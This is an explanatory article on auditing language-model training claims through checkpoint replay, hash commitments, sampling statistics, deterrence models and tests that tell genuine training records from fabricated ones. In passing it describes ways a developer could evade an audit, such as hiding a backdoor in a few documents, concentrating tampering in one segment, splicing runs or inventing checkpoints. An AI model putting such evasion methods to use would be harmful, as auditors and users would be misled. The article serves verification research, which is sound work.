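# Auditing whether a developer trained a language model as declared

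## What a developer declares and what an auditor checks

A language model is a program that predicts text by calculating with a very large set of numbers, its weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them slightly in each of thousands of rounds of calculation on text. The finished weights contain no readable record of their training, so people outside the company that trained a model usually have to trust the company's account of what went into it. A training audit checks that account. The developer, who trains the model, hands over a declaration that lists the training data in order of use, the model's architecture, the training settings, the code and the random seeds. An auditor, perhaps a regulator or a customer, then tests whether the declared computation produces that model.

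*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) gives the practical reason for auditors to want a list of a model's training data. An auditor who knows that a model was trained on texts about writing cyber-exploits knows where to look for dangerous abilities, which outside tests can miss if the developer has hidden them. But a developer with something to hide can also falsify the list.

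*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) gives a full declaration for a model with 1.61 billion weights. It lists four public text collections holding about 450 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which the run used 400 billion, and a rule that turns one seed, the number 42, into a fixed order of documents. It also gives the network's 24 layers and their sizes, the amount of text in each step, and the learning rate, which scales each change to the weights and climbs for 667 steps before falling to a tenth of its peak. The declaration also includes a rule in the training code that skipped five updates whenever a measure of instability passed a threshold, which happened twice in 80,957 steps. An auditor who did not know that rule would apply updates that the real run skipped, and would get different weights from then on.

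### One training step

A training step is one update of the weights. It begins with a batch, a small slice of the training data. The model makes predictions on the batch, and the loss measures how wrong they are. The program then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change as each weight increases. Finally, the optimizer, a rule for updating the weights, uses the gradient to adjust each weight to lower the loss.

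Take a model with a single weight, w = 0.5, which predicts a number by multiplying its input by w. The batch holds one example, with input 2 and correct answer 3. The model predicts 1. With the squared error as the loss, the loss is (1 − 3)² = 4, and the gradient is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means that raising w lowers the loss. The simplest optimizer subtracts the learning rate times the gradient, so at a learning rate of 0.01 the new weight is 0.5 + 0.08 = 0.58. Changing any one part of the set-up changes the result:

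| Set-up | Gradient | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| As above | −8 | 0.58 |
| Different batch (input 1, answer 1) | −1 | 0.51 |
| Different learning rate (0.02) | −8 | 0.66 |
| Different architecture (input times w²) | −10 | 0.60 |

Suppose the developer declares the set-up in the top row but trained on the other batch. The developer's record then contains 0.51, which does not match the 0.58 that the auditor calculates. An auditor checks a real model the same way, but with billions of weights instead of one.

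### The training state

The optimizer in this example used only the current gradient. Most real ones also use past gradients. A common kind keeps a running total. At each step it multiplies the old total by 0.9, adds the new gradient, and subtracts the new total times the learning rate from the weight. If the old total was 0, the weight goes from 0.5 to 0.58 as before. If the old total was −5, the new total is −12.5 and the weight goes to 0.625. The starting weight, batch and learning rate are the same in both cases, so an auditor who has the saved weight but not the old total cannot tell which result is right.

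For this reason an auditor needs the whole training state, meaning everything that the next step depends on. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, describe a system for checking fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that a customer has bought from an outside provider. Their list of what a saved state must contain is a good general one:

- the weights that training changes
- the optimizer's memory, which in the widely used AdamW optimizer is two running averages for every weight
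- the position in the learning-rate schedule, and the optimizer's step counters
- the state of the random-number generator
- the place reached in the data

A training step takes the old state and a batch and produces the new state, written (Sᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) → Sᵢ. If the declared state omits any item, an honest developer's run can fail to reproduce. The state includes the run's position in the data, which is more than a single number. For OPEN-1B, the position includes the count of documents already taken from each source, the state of the generator that picks the next source, and the leftover text waiting to fill the next window.

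A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state, and a segment is the steps between two neighbouring checkpoints. Some schemes, including the one that Choi and colleagues tested, define checkpoints as weights only, but Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that they should also include the optimizer's state when training uses an optimizer of the Adam family. The declaration, checkpoints and logs make up the training record. To check a step, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, recomputes the steps from there, and compares each result with the record. With a checkpoint every five steps, checking step 37 means loading the state after step 35 and recomputing steps 36 and 37. Donaghy and colleagues released a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Closer spacing makes each check shorter, but storage limits how close the spacing can be, since one checkpoint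 of a large model can take up terabytes.

### Fixing the record before the draw

Replaying the whole training run would take about as much compute as the original, so auditors usually replay a sample of steps. If the developer could still edit the record after learning which steps the auditor had picked, it could cheat by producing honest work only for those. The record therefore has to be final before the auditor picks them.

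Hashes let a developer do this without handing over the record itself. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one character of the file gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different files with the same hash. Publishing a file's hash therefore commits the developer to the file's contents while keeping them private. If the developer later produces an altered version, its hash will not match the published one. Xia and colleagues add a random 256-bit number, called a salt, to each step's record before hashing it. Without the salt, someone could guess what a short record contained, hash each guess and look for a match.

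A run has thousands of steps, and a Merkle tree reduces their hashes to one. With four records, the developer hashes each of them, then hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together, and then hashes those two results into a single root. To open the third record later, the developer supplies the record with its salt, the hash of the fourth, and the combined hash of the first two. From these the auditor recomputes the root and compares it with the published one. The number of extra hashes the developer must supply grows slowly with the number of records, and opening one record out of 1,024 takes ten.

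In the protocol of Xia and colleagues, the developer seals the run by fixing the root, and the auditor acknowledges the seal. A public source of random numbers determines which steps to check only after that acknowledgment. Shavit suggests that the developer commit to the data and settings even earlier, before training starts. The developer does not know the final weights at that point, so it cannot tailor a false declaration to fit them. It is not obvious how to commit this early for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during training.

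Sealing a record with a hash doesn't make the record true. A developer can seal an invented loss value as easily as a real one, and the hash will still match whenever an auditor checks it.

### Records without recomputation

Most existing documentation about models also relies on the developer's own account. Developers write model cards, the descriptions posted beside a model, by hand, and *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) classes them as self-declared statements. The paper proposes a signed AI bill of materials, an inventory of the data, base model, software and settings that went into a model. A neutral platform runs the training job, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the inventory. Anyone with the platform's public key can then confirm that nobody has altered the inventory or swapped a file. Checking the signature does not repeat the training, so the reader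 has to trust that the platform observed it. To support that trust, the platform does not let users run their own code. So far it handles only preset classification and regression jobs, which are far simpler than training a large language model.

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) relies on hardware instead. A security chip on the server's motherboard measures the software the machine runs and ties the hashes of the training inputs to the resulting weights. Aguirre and Millet chose this approach because they thought retraining could not validate a bill of materials, since it costs too much and does not give the same weights twice. OPEN-1B has since removed the second obstacle for at least one model. Aguirre and Millet's demonstration covers only fine-tuning and does not detect poisoned data.

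*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a broader record, called an audit trail. This is a dated, tamper-evident log of a model's whole life, covering dataset versions, training runs, test results, who approved a release and which requirements someone waived. In the paper's example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and months later the bank has to find out which version was answering customers that day and who had authorised it. Replaying the training would not provide that information. However, a log entry stating that a run used a certain dataset is still only a claim, even if the log is tamper-evident.

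*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) examines a ledger for reinforcement learning that allows exact replay of the environment, the simulated world in which the system acts. The paper points out that a perfect match between the replay and the ledger shows that the stored actions and outcomes are intact and can be regenerated. It does not show that the claimed training procedure produced them, because nobody has recomputed the training.

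### Why an honest replay may not match

Rounding makes it harder to get a plain yes or no from recomputing the steps. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so it rounds after nearly every addition, and the order of the additions determines what the rounding discards. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) gives the example of adding 10³⁰, −10³⁰ and 1. Adding the first two gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. But if the computer first adds 1 to −10³⁰, the 1 is too small to change the rounded result, so adding 10³⁰ gives 0.

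Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most training, split long sums into thousands of parts and combine them in an order that depends on the hardware and sometimes on timing. The order usually changes a single sum only slightly. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) reports that shuffling a list of a million random numbers changed the total in one case by about 4 × 10⁻¹³. But that test used high-precision numbers, and language models train with much less precise ones.

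In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-weight model on four GPUs instead of two, with everything else identical. Spreading the model over more chips changes where partial sums are combined. Even before training, some of the model's next-word predictions changed, and during training the losses differed. In a 4-bit number format, 18 times as many predictions changed as in the usual 16-bit format. Repeating the run on the same two GPUs gave bit-identical results, so the differences came from the layout rather than from cheating.

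Such differences grow over a long run, because each step starts from the weights left by the previous one. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of the initial weights can lead to a vastly different final model. An auditor who replayed a whole run on other hardware could therefore end up far from an honest developer's result. Checkpoints limit this growth to one segment, because each replay starts from a recorded state. The auditor can then accept small mismatches within each segment, but Xia and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could accumulate changes of that size. Alternatively, both sides can use software that produces identical bits on both machines, but this slows training.

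### Five questions about one model

Replay directly tests whether the developer carried out the declared steps. Choi and colleagues call this property faithfulness, meaning that training as declared produces the recorded checkpoints. An exact match shows this only for the segments the auditor replays, and the probability of catching a false segment depends on how many are checked. A match also doesn't show that earlier segments were computed correctly. If a developer tampers with the state at step 50 and computes every later step correctly, the later steps will still match when replayed.

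Replay alone cannot establish uniqueness, the property that no other declaration could feasibly fit the same weights. In the one-weight example, the batch with input 1 and answer 1 also leads from 0.5 to 0.58 if the learning rate is 0.08, so two different declarations would pass the same replay. Matching billions of weights this way is far harder, but a developer can use crude shortcuts. It can declare the finished weights as the "random" starting weights or, as Shavit notes, report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. The auditor therefore also needs rules about what counts as a legitimate run, for instance that the starting weights must come from a known random-number generator and a short seed.

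A developer may also do training that it did not declare. If it adds batches to a declared segment, the segment's end state changes, so replaying the segment exposes them. But the auditor may never replay it. Choi and colleagues concede that their checks would miss a modest amount of data added in a few segments, and Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Some of the violations that sampling is most likely to miss are therefore serious. No replay can cover training before the first checkpoint, which is another reason to require a verifiable random start. Shavit also observes that a complete record of one model does not prove that the company has trained no others.

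If an auditor can settle all three matters, the finding is adherence, meaning that the developer trained this model as declared. But customers may be using a different model. Aguirre and Millet describe a provider that has one model certified and deploys another without users knowing. Anyone can hash published weights to check that they match the audited version, but people who use a model through a website can't do this because they don't have the weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists verifying that the deployed version matches the audited one as an unsolved problem. It adds that a deployed product often combines several models and filters, which may change more often than anyone audits them.

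An auditor needs separate evidence about how the model behaves. They can be certain which 400 billion tokens went into training and still not know what the model learned from them. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that an exact audit makes an auditor "absolutely certain which biases may be present", though they accept that it does not remove those biases. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* uses "verification" for checking a claim against a specification and "assessment" for finding out what a system can do and what effects it may have. Xia and colleagues likewise put harmful data that the developer has openly committed to outside the scope of their audit. If the declared data includes poisoned documents, every step will replay correctly, and the auditor will have to test the finished model or read the data closely to find the backdoor.

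## How much of a run must be checked, and at what cost

Choi and colleagues rule out full replay as a routine method because a government would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers it audited combined. Checking only a sample of the run can miss a false segment. The chance of catching one is simple to calculate, and is very high if the developer falsified much of the run but low if they changed very little.

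### What a valid audit has to achieve

Choi and colleagues define a valid audit by two error rates. Let D* be the data that the developer really used, in order, M* the real settings and W* the final weights. The developer also supplies supporting evidence J*, which in practice means the checkpoints. The auditor's procedure V takes all of this as input and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject. Chance enters through small hardware differences during training and through the auditor's random choice of what to check. The audit is valid if it meets two conditions:

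- An honest declaration passes: Pr[V(D*, M*, J*, W*) = 1] ≥ 1 − δ₁.
- A false one fails: for any D ≠ D*, with any M and J that the developer could feasibly compute, Pr[V(D, M, J, W*) = 0] ≥ 1 − δ₂.

The false-alarm rate δ₁ and the miss rate δ₂ must both be far below one half.

The condition on false declarations is very demanding. It applies even if the declared dataset differs from the true one by a single document, and even if the developer is willing to use more computation on the forgery than on the training. Earlier "proof-of-learning" schemes, designed to settle who owns a model, only had to stop forgers who used less computation than the original run. However, the definition covers only false data, not the full declaration, so it excludes a developer who is truthful about the data but lies about the learning rate.

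To meet this condition, an audit needs both faithfulness and uniqueness. The auditor tests faithfulness by replaying a segment from its starting checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁ and comparing the result, Ŵᵢ, with the recorded Wᵢ:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ average of ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ and ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖

The bars stand for distance, so the formula compares the mismatch with how far the weights moved during the segment. The auditor accepts an error below some tolerance. A looser tolerance means fewer false alarms and more misses.

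Since replay can't establish uniqueness, Choi and colleagues remove the choices that a forger would need. The developer hashes every item of data, then hashes the list of hashes together with a 32-bit number of its own choosing to get the seed for both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one document changes both, so the developer can't adjust the data step by step to steer a second run towards the same final weights. The argument that this makes forgery infeasible is informal and has known exceptions, such as a model with a single linear layer, which ends up near the same weights from any start. Large networks can reach very different weights from different starts, so Choi and colleagues expect the method to work for them.

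They don't claim to have met their own definition. An efficient audit will almost certainly miss a few changed items, so they aim to detect larger falsifications and list narrower goals an auditor might set, such as detecting that a developer trained on more than some multiple of the declared amount of data.

### The chance of catching an altered segment

Suppose a run has N segments, the developer altered k of them, and the auditor replays s, picked at random without repeats. There are C(N, s) possible samples, where C(N, s) = N!/(s!(N − s)!) is the number of ways to choose s things out of N, and all are equally likely. The auditor misses every alteration only if the whole sample comes from the N − k honest segments, which can happen in C(N − k, s) ways. So:

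chance of catching at least one = 1 − C(N − k, s)/C(N, s)

If the developer altered two of ten segments and the auditor replays three at random, the first pick misses the altered segments with probability 8/10, the second with 7/9 and the third with 6/8. The product is 0.47, so the auditor catches the developer 53% of the time.

Now take a run of 100,000 steps, cut into 1,000 segments of 100 steps each. Replaying 50 segments repeats 5% of the training.

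| Altered segments | Chance of catching one by replaying 50 | Segments to replay for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 950 |
| 10 | 40% | 258 |
| 100 | 99.6% | 29 |

For a single altered segment, the formula reduces to s/N, so a 95% chance of catching it requires replaying 95% of the run. Another sampling method can't improve on this if the developer knows the method, because any method that favours some segments must neglect others, and the developer can put the alteration where the auditor is least likely to look. Sampling guided by training signals, such as sudden changes in the loss, helps only if the alteration leaves a signal.

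The table also shows that the number of replays needed depends far more on the share of the run that the developer altered than on the run's length. If a tenth of the segments are false, 29 replays give a 95% chance of finding one whether the run has a thousand segments or a million. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) approximate the chance of detection as 1 − (1 − π)ᵏ, where π is the fraction of segments sampled and k is the number altered. Their system, AFTUNE, audits fine-tuning and model use on a cloud provider's machines. In their example, a client who samples 1% of 1,000 blocks has about a 65% chance of catching a provider who tampered with 100 of them. They conclude that the provider's best strategy is to concentrate the tampering in as few blocks as possible.

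Shorter segments make an alteration that spans many steps easier to catch. Suppose the developer added undeclared data throughout 100 consecutive steps, which fill exactly one segment in the example. If the checkpoints were ten steps apart, the same alteration would cover ten of the 10,000 segments, and replaying 5% of the run would catch it 40% of the time instead of 5%. But the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints, and an alteration confined to a single step would still go undetected 95% of the time.

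Shavit applies similar arithmetic to inspections of physical chips, where each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. An inspector needs to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. If a developer owns 100,000 chips, inspectors need about 13,300 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a run the size of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model. They need only 60 for a run with roughly 220 times as much computation, because it has to occupy far more of the chips.

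### When the formula holds

The formula assumes that the developer fixes the record before the draw and can't predict the draw, and that replay exposes every altered segment.

The protocol of Xia and colleagues requires that the developer can't choose among several seals of the record or several random numbers. The sample depends on both the sealed record and a public random number, so a developer that could reseal the record with new salts after seeing the random number could keep trying until the sample missed every altered segment. Even with 100 altered segments in the example, about one draw in 220 misses them all, and each new attempt takes only some hashing.

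If the audit begins during training, the provider may be able to predict the checks. AFTUNE checks blocks inside a secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor, on the provider's own machines. The provider can notice when the enclave is busy and learn how often the client checks, and perhaps which parts of the run. Jin and colleagues recommend starting the audit only after the provider has submitted all its commitments.

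If the auditor accepts small mismatches, an alteration that stays within the tolerance doesn't count towards k, the number of segments that replay would reject. The count also changes if the auditor samples single steps. Suppose the developer saved checkpoints every five steps and altered step 37. An auditor who picks step 38, 39 or 40 starts from the checkpoint after step 35 and replays step 37 on the way, so four picks, including step 37 itself, can expose the same alteration. Xia and colleagues therefore count the picks that replay would reject, not the altered steps. If the developer skipped five updates in a 200-step run, ten random picks have a 23% chance of including a skipped update but a 55% chance of making the auditor replay one.

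If the auditor excused missing files, a developer could easily evade a check by withholding them. Xia and colleagues treat a record the provider fails to produce as a failed check, and Shavit argues that refusing an audit should count as a sign of guilt, as it does in finance.

Checking more segments also makes a false alarm against an honest developer more likely. If each honest segment has a 0.1% chance of failing because of a technical fault, an audit of 50 segments raises a false alarm about 5% of the time. Choi and colleagues suggest replaying a failed segment several times to see whether the mismatch is well outside the normal variation between runs.

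### What "overhead" can mean

The audit cost ratio is the auditor's computation divided by the computation of the original training run:

audit cost ratio = (r × (n + e) + h)/T

T is the number of steps in the run, n is the number in the sample, and e is the number of extra steps the auditor replays only to reach a sampled one. r is the compute used by a replayed step relative to an original step, and h is the compute used by hashing and other tests, in units of one training step. In the example, replaying 50 whole segments gives n = 5,000 and e = 0, so the ratio is 5% when r = 1 and h is close to zero.

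The extra steps add up when the auditor samples single steps, because each one must be replayed from the checkpoint before it. In the same run, a randomly chosen step lies on average 50.5 steps into its segment, so checking 50 scattered steps means replaying about 2,525. More frequent checkpoints reduce the replaying but take the developer more time to write. Xia and colleagues modelled an audit of ten sampled steps in a 200-step run on a model with 7 billion weights. With a checkpoint every 20 steps, the auditor replays about 86 steps, and the developer spends 0.2% of its training time writing checkpoints. With a checkpoint every step, the auditor replays ten steps and the developer spends 4.8%. Careless bookkeeping can make the auditor replay more steps than the run contains. When their software checked every step of a 100-step run one at a time, it replayed 395 steps because it repeatedly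 restarted from the same checkpoints.

The factor r can also be large. Jin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-weight model on 2,048 examples in 115 seconds on graphics processors. Checking one block, which covered four of the model's layers over 16 steps, took 122 seconds in the enclave. The enclave runs on ordinary processors, which are cheaper and leave the graphics processors free, so the two times can't be directly compared as costs. But they show that checking 1% of a run can take more than 1% of the training time.

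Choi and colleagues report that their statistical tests, which measure how well the checkpoints fit a small part of the data, use 1.3% as much compute as training. The tests compute losses on four samples, each 1% the size of the training data, and a loss takes about a third as much compute as a training update, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3. This figure excludes replay. Their main experiment had 18 segments, so replaying one would add 5.6% and bring the total to about 7%.

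Developer overhead is the extra work needed to make a training run auditable. The developer does this work on every step, even if no audit ever happens. For a 7-billion-weight model, Xia and colleagues measured 13.4% to 49.9% more training time, depending on the length of the texts. Nearly all of the increase came from forcing the chips to add numbers in a fixed order, while hashing and sealing the records added less than 1%. Their replay needs the same type of chip and the same software. Donaghy and colleagues required identical bits on different kinds of hardware, and their training ran about five times slower than with PyTorch, the standard software, even without hashing the training state after every step. With that hashing on, as in the released run, their measured speeds imply a slowdown of 6.7 times. On a single machine with the usual 16-bit numbers, the slowdown was 12.2 times without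 hashing.

Proof cost is the computation a developer needs to generate a cryptographic proof that the auditor can check without repeating the original computation. Jin and colleagues cite a system that needs up to 15 minutes of extra work for a single word or word-piece from a 13-billion-weight model. Training a model takes more computation than using it in this way. The cost model of Xia and colleagues assumes that proving a training step takes 273 GPU-seconds and recomputing it takes 1.7. The proof figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a small-model pilot in which two of 17 components failed. A scheme of this kind can have a tiny audit cost ratio and still require far too much computation to be usable.

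| Measure | Who pays | What increases it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit cost ratio | Auditor | More replayed steps, slower replay |
| Developer overhead | Developer | Exact reproducibility, frequent checkpoints |
| Proof cost | Usually the developer | More steps to prove, larger models |

Papers call all three "overhead", but one can be small while the total is large. Suppose ordinary training would cost $10 million and reproducible software makes it five times as expensive. The auditable run costs $50 million, and replaying 5% of it costs $2.5 million. The audit cost ratio is only 5%, but making the run auditable and auditing it have added $42.5 million to a $10 million project. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper on agreements between rival states, Cankaya expects verification equipment to be accepted only if it costs less than 10%, and ideally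 less than 1%, as much as the hardware it monitors. If an auditor could afford to replay only 1% of the run in the example, the chance of catching at least one of ten altered segments would fall from 40% to just under 10%.

### Deterrence at modest odds

A 40% chance of catching a cheat may be enough to stop a developer from trying, according to an argument from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) studied parties who compute something jointly from private data. Earlier work assumed that a dishonest party would either follow the rules while trying to learn the others' data, or cheat in any way it could, even if it would be caught. Aumann and Lindell added the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. They thought this described many companies and governments, for which being caught would be too embarrassing. Protocols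 that only have to deter such a party can be much more efficient.

Shavit treats the developer as a covert adversary, as do Choi and colleagues. The security guarantee against such an adversary has a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a way of cheating would succeed with probability p, the honest parties catch it with probability at least ε × p.

The factor ε has to hold for every way of cheating, including altering a single segment. In the example, a developer who does that has a 5% chance of being caught, so ε is only 0.05, which makes sampled replay look weaker than the best figures in the table. One of Aumann and Lindell's protocols reaches about 0.9 by having one party prepare ten interchangeable copies of an encrypted circuit, of which the other party opens nine. The first party can cheat undetected only by guessing which copy will stay closed. Training segments aren't interchangeable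 copies, and an altered one goes undetected if it is among the 950 that the auditor doesn't replay.

How much deterrence a given chance provides depends on the stakes. Xia and colleagues let G be what the developer gains from undetected cheating and Λ what it loses if caught. With a chance P of being caught, cheating has a negative expected payoff when:

Λ/G > (1 − P)/P

At P = 5%, the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain. At 40%, it has to be about 1.5 times the gain, and at 99.6%, even a penalty of 1% of the gain is enough. The model assumes that the developer makes a single decision and cares only about the average outcome, and that someone can enforce the penalty. Xia and colleagues didn't test whether an audit deters anyone.

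Repeated audits strengthen the deterrent. If a developer alters one segment in every run and each alteration has a 5% chance of being detected, the developer has about a 50% chance of being caught within 14 runs and a 90% chance within 45. Jin and colleagues add that a single detection destroys trust permanently, so a developer with a long future in the business has more to lose.

### Where deterrence fails

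The developer chooses how much to alter, and a smaller alteration doesn't necessarily bring a smaller gain. A backdoor may take only a few documents, which fit easily into one segment. If secret access to a widely used model were worth $100 million to the developer, deterrence with a 5% chance of discovery would require a penalty above $1.9 billion. There may be no penalty large enough to deter a government seeking a military advantage. Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the run among many auditors who together replay every step. A single altered segment then can't escape by going unchecked, but the total cost is again that of a full replay.

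Deterrence also weakens if the developer can explain a mismatch away. Cankaya points out that a failed check alone doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a stray particle that flipped a bit in memory, or an error in the auditor's software. If only one mismatch in four leads to a penalty and the developer otherwise keeps its gain, the 40% chance of being caught becomes a 10% chance of being punished, and the penalty needed to deter cheating rises from 1.5 times the gain to about nine times.

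Punishing every mismatch could mean punishing mostly honest developers. Suppose that one developer in 100 cheats, by altering ten segments, and that honest faults cause a false alarm in 5% of audits. Only about one alarm in 12 would then come from a cheat. Replaying the segment on another machine can rule out a fault on the auditor's side, but not one in the developer's machine during training, because such a fault makes the recorded state wrong, just as tampering would. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what its usual false alarms look like. Cankaya also proposes that both sides agree in advance on steps for investigating a mismatch, each requiring more disclosure, until they can attribute it to error or malice.

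A penalty to reputation also requires that other people believe the auditor. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) identifies this as a drawback of the original covert model, in which a party that catches a cheat can't prove it to anyone else. Asharov and Orlandi later added a proof that any third party can check, and *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) explains that this kind of proof reveals nothing about the honest parties' private data. Ordinary replay doesn't produce such a proof. The sealed record ties the developer to the faulty segment, but an outsider needs the weights and data to confirm the fault, and developers usually keep both secret. A developer could therefore deny the finding publicly while refusing to release the evidence. Narrowing the dispute to a single step would reduce what the developer has to disclose, but someone other than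 the auditor would still have to see what is disclosed.

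## Experiments on telling genuine training records from fabricated ones

Replay exposes a false segment only if the auditor picks it. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that use little enough computation to run on every segment, and have tried them on training records they falsified themselves.

### Proof-of-Learning

Most of this work builds on a scheme from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) for settling disputes over who owns a model. A thief who copies the finished weights has no record of the training that produced them, so the real owner can prove ownership by presenting that record.

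During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and logs the training settings, which examples went into each batch, and hashes of those examples. The developer then encrypts the record so that only the auditor can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a date. This stops a thief from copying the record and claiming to have had it first.

The auditor first checks the starting weights. If the developer says they were random, a statistical test compares the weights in each layer with the distribution the developer named. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, a small image classifier failed this test after seven training steps on average and a larger one after a single step, when both were still barely better than guessing. A developer who started from an existing model also has to supply a training record for that model.

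Next, for each pass through the data, Jia and colleagues have the auditor replay the segments in which the weights changed most. They expected honest training to produce small changes and a forger's errors to be easiest to see in large ones.

An honest replay rarely gives exactly the recorded weights, so the auditor needs a scale for judging how close is close enough. Jia and colleagues use this one:

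normalised error = d(W′, W) ÷ d(W¹, W²)

Here d is a distance, W is the recorded checkpoint and W′ is the result of the auditor's replay. W¹ and W² are the final weights of two models that share an architecture and a dataset but had different random starts and data orders. An error near 0 means the replay agrees with the record, while an error near 1 means the two checkpoints are as far apart as W¹ and W². The auditor sets the tolerance above the largest error that honest replays produce and well below 1.

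For a classifier trained for 78,000 steps on small photographs, replaying one step at a time gave an error of 0.001. Replaying the whole run in one go gave 0.955, so an honest developer would have looked almost like one that had not trained the model. Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced the error only to 0.569, and they slowed training and made the model less accurate. Saving a checkpoint after each pass through the data, as many developers already do, worked better.

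Choi and colleagues instead divide the error by how far the weights moved during the segment, which makes their test stricter. Suppose a segment should move the weights by 1% of the distance between unrelated models, but the developer skipped it and recorded no movement. Dividing by the distance between unrelated models gives an error of only 0.01, while Choi and colleagues' scale gives 2, the highest possible value.

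Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from finished weights to a convincing training record would take at least as much work as training. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues note in *SciCheck* (2026) that later researchers nevertheless produced false records that passed the check with less work than honest training requires.

### A seed that depends on the data

Choi and colleagues responded in 2023 with a set of defences. The first is their data-dependent seed, which fixes both the starting weights and the data order:

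s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items of data, ∘ joins strings end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that lets a developer run several experiments on the same data. The developer also can't hand-pick the validation set, which consists of the last items in the resulting order and is used to test the model on data it hasn't trained on.

A forger has to finish the dataset before learning the starting weights, so they can't tailor the batches to those weights. The auditor can recompute the seed from the hashes alone, without seeing every document.

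A forger could still try many seeds and hope that one leads to the right weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is hopeless for ordinary networks. The units within a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, and a layer of b units has b! such arrangements. Swapping units in the starting weights produces the same swap in the finished weights, and all these starting points are equally likely. Training therefore has an enormous number of equally likely end points, and a random seed will almost never lead to a particular one. The argument requires the end points to be far apart, which isn't always true. For instance, if the correct answer to every training example is 0, a small network can end with all its weights at 0 wherever it started.

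The seed is useful only if the auditor can tell whether the developer trained in the order it determines. Choi and colleagues developed a second defence to check this.

### The memorisation test

A language model fits a piece of text best just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure it with a memorisation score for each item d and checkpoint W:

M(d, W) = average loss on the validation set − loss on d

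They then calculate how much the score rises over a segment, M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁). Suppose the loss before the segment is 3.4 on both the validation set and a declared document, so the score is 0. After the segment, the loss is 3.3 on the validation set and 3.1 on the document, so the score has risen by 0.2. If the model hadn't trained on the document, the loss on the document would have fallen about as much as the validation loss, and the score would have stayed near 0.

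To check the data order, the auditor finds the median rise over a sample of the whole dataset and counts how many items from the declared segment exceed it. If the declared order is false, each item has an even chance of exceeding the median. The auditor would then expect about 50 of 100 items to exceed it, and 65 or more would do so only about 0.2% of the time. A high count supports the developer's claim because it shows that the checkpoint fits the declared order better than a random order.

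The score also gives an estimate of how much declared data the developer left out. The auditor sorts the validation items by their rise and marks off the lowest tenth. A document that the developer left out behaves like a validation item, since the model trained on neither, so about a tenth of such documents fall below the mark. Documents that the model did train on rarely do. The estimate is:

λ = share of declared items below the mark ÷ share of validation items below the mark

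If the developer left out a fraction κ of the segment, the omitted items that fall below the mark make up κ × 10% of the declared items, so λ should be at least κ. For example, if the developer left out half the data and 1% of the rest falls below the mark, the total share below the mark is 5% + 0.5% = 5.5%, and λ is 0.55. The estimate is an upper limit on the omission, so a high value doesn't prove cheating, but the auditor can use it to choose which segments to replay.

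### What the tests caught in GPT-2 and Pythia

For their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 2019 model design with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, 18 in all. They also used published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. Pythia is a family of open models whose makers released the exact order of the training data.

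In the honest GPT-2 run, the average memorisation score of each segment's data peaked at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. The pattern disappeared when the researchers compared the checkpoints with a random data order. It persisted in a second pass through the data, and in Pythia it became clearer as the models grew. In the smallest Pythia model it weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low, but in the largest it remained clear in the last checkpoints.

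The researchers then falsified records in several ways. First they spliced two GPT-2 runs together after the ninth checkpoint. A developer might do this to hide what happened early in the second run. Random replay would probably miss the splice, because only the join is false. A third defence, which measures the distance between neighbouring checkpoints, showed a jump at the join. The memorisation scores also revealed the join, because the later checkpoints had no trace of the data used before it.

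A forger can avoid the jump by inventing checkpoints that lead gradually from one real state to another. Choi and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. They could make the validation loss look normal, but the invented checkpoints lacked the memorisation peak. For GPT-2, a sample of 1% of the data was enough to show that the peak was missing.

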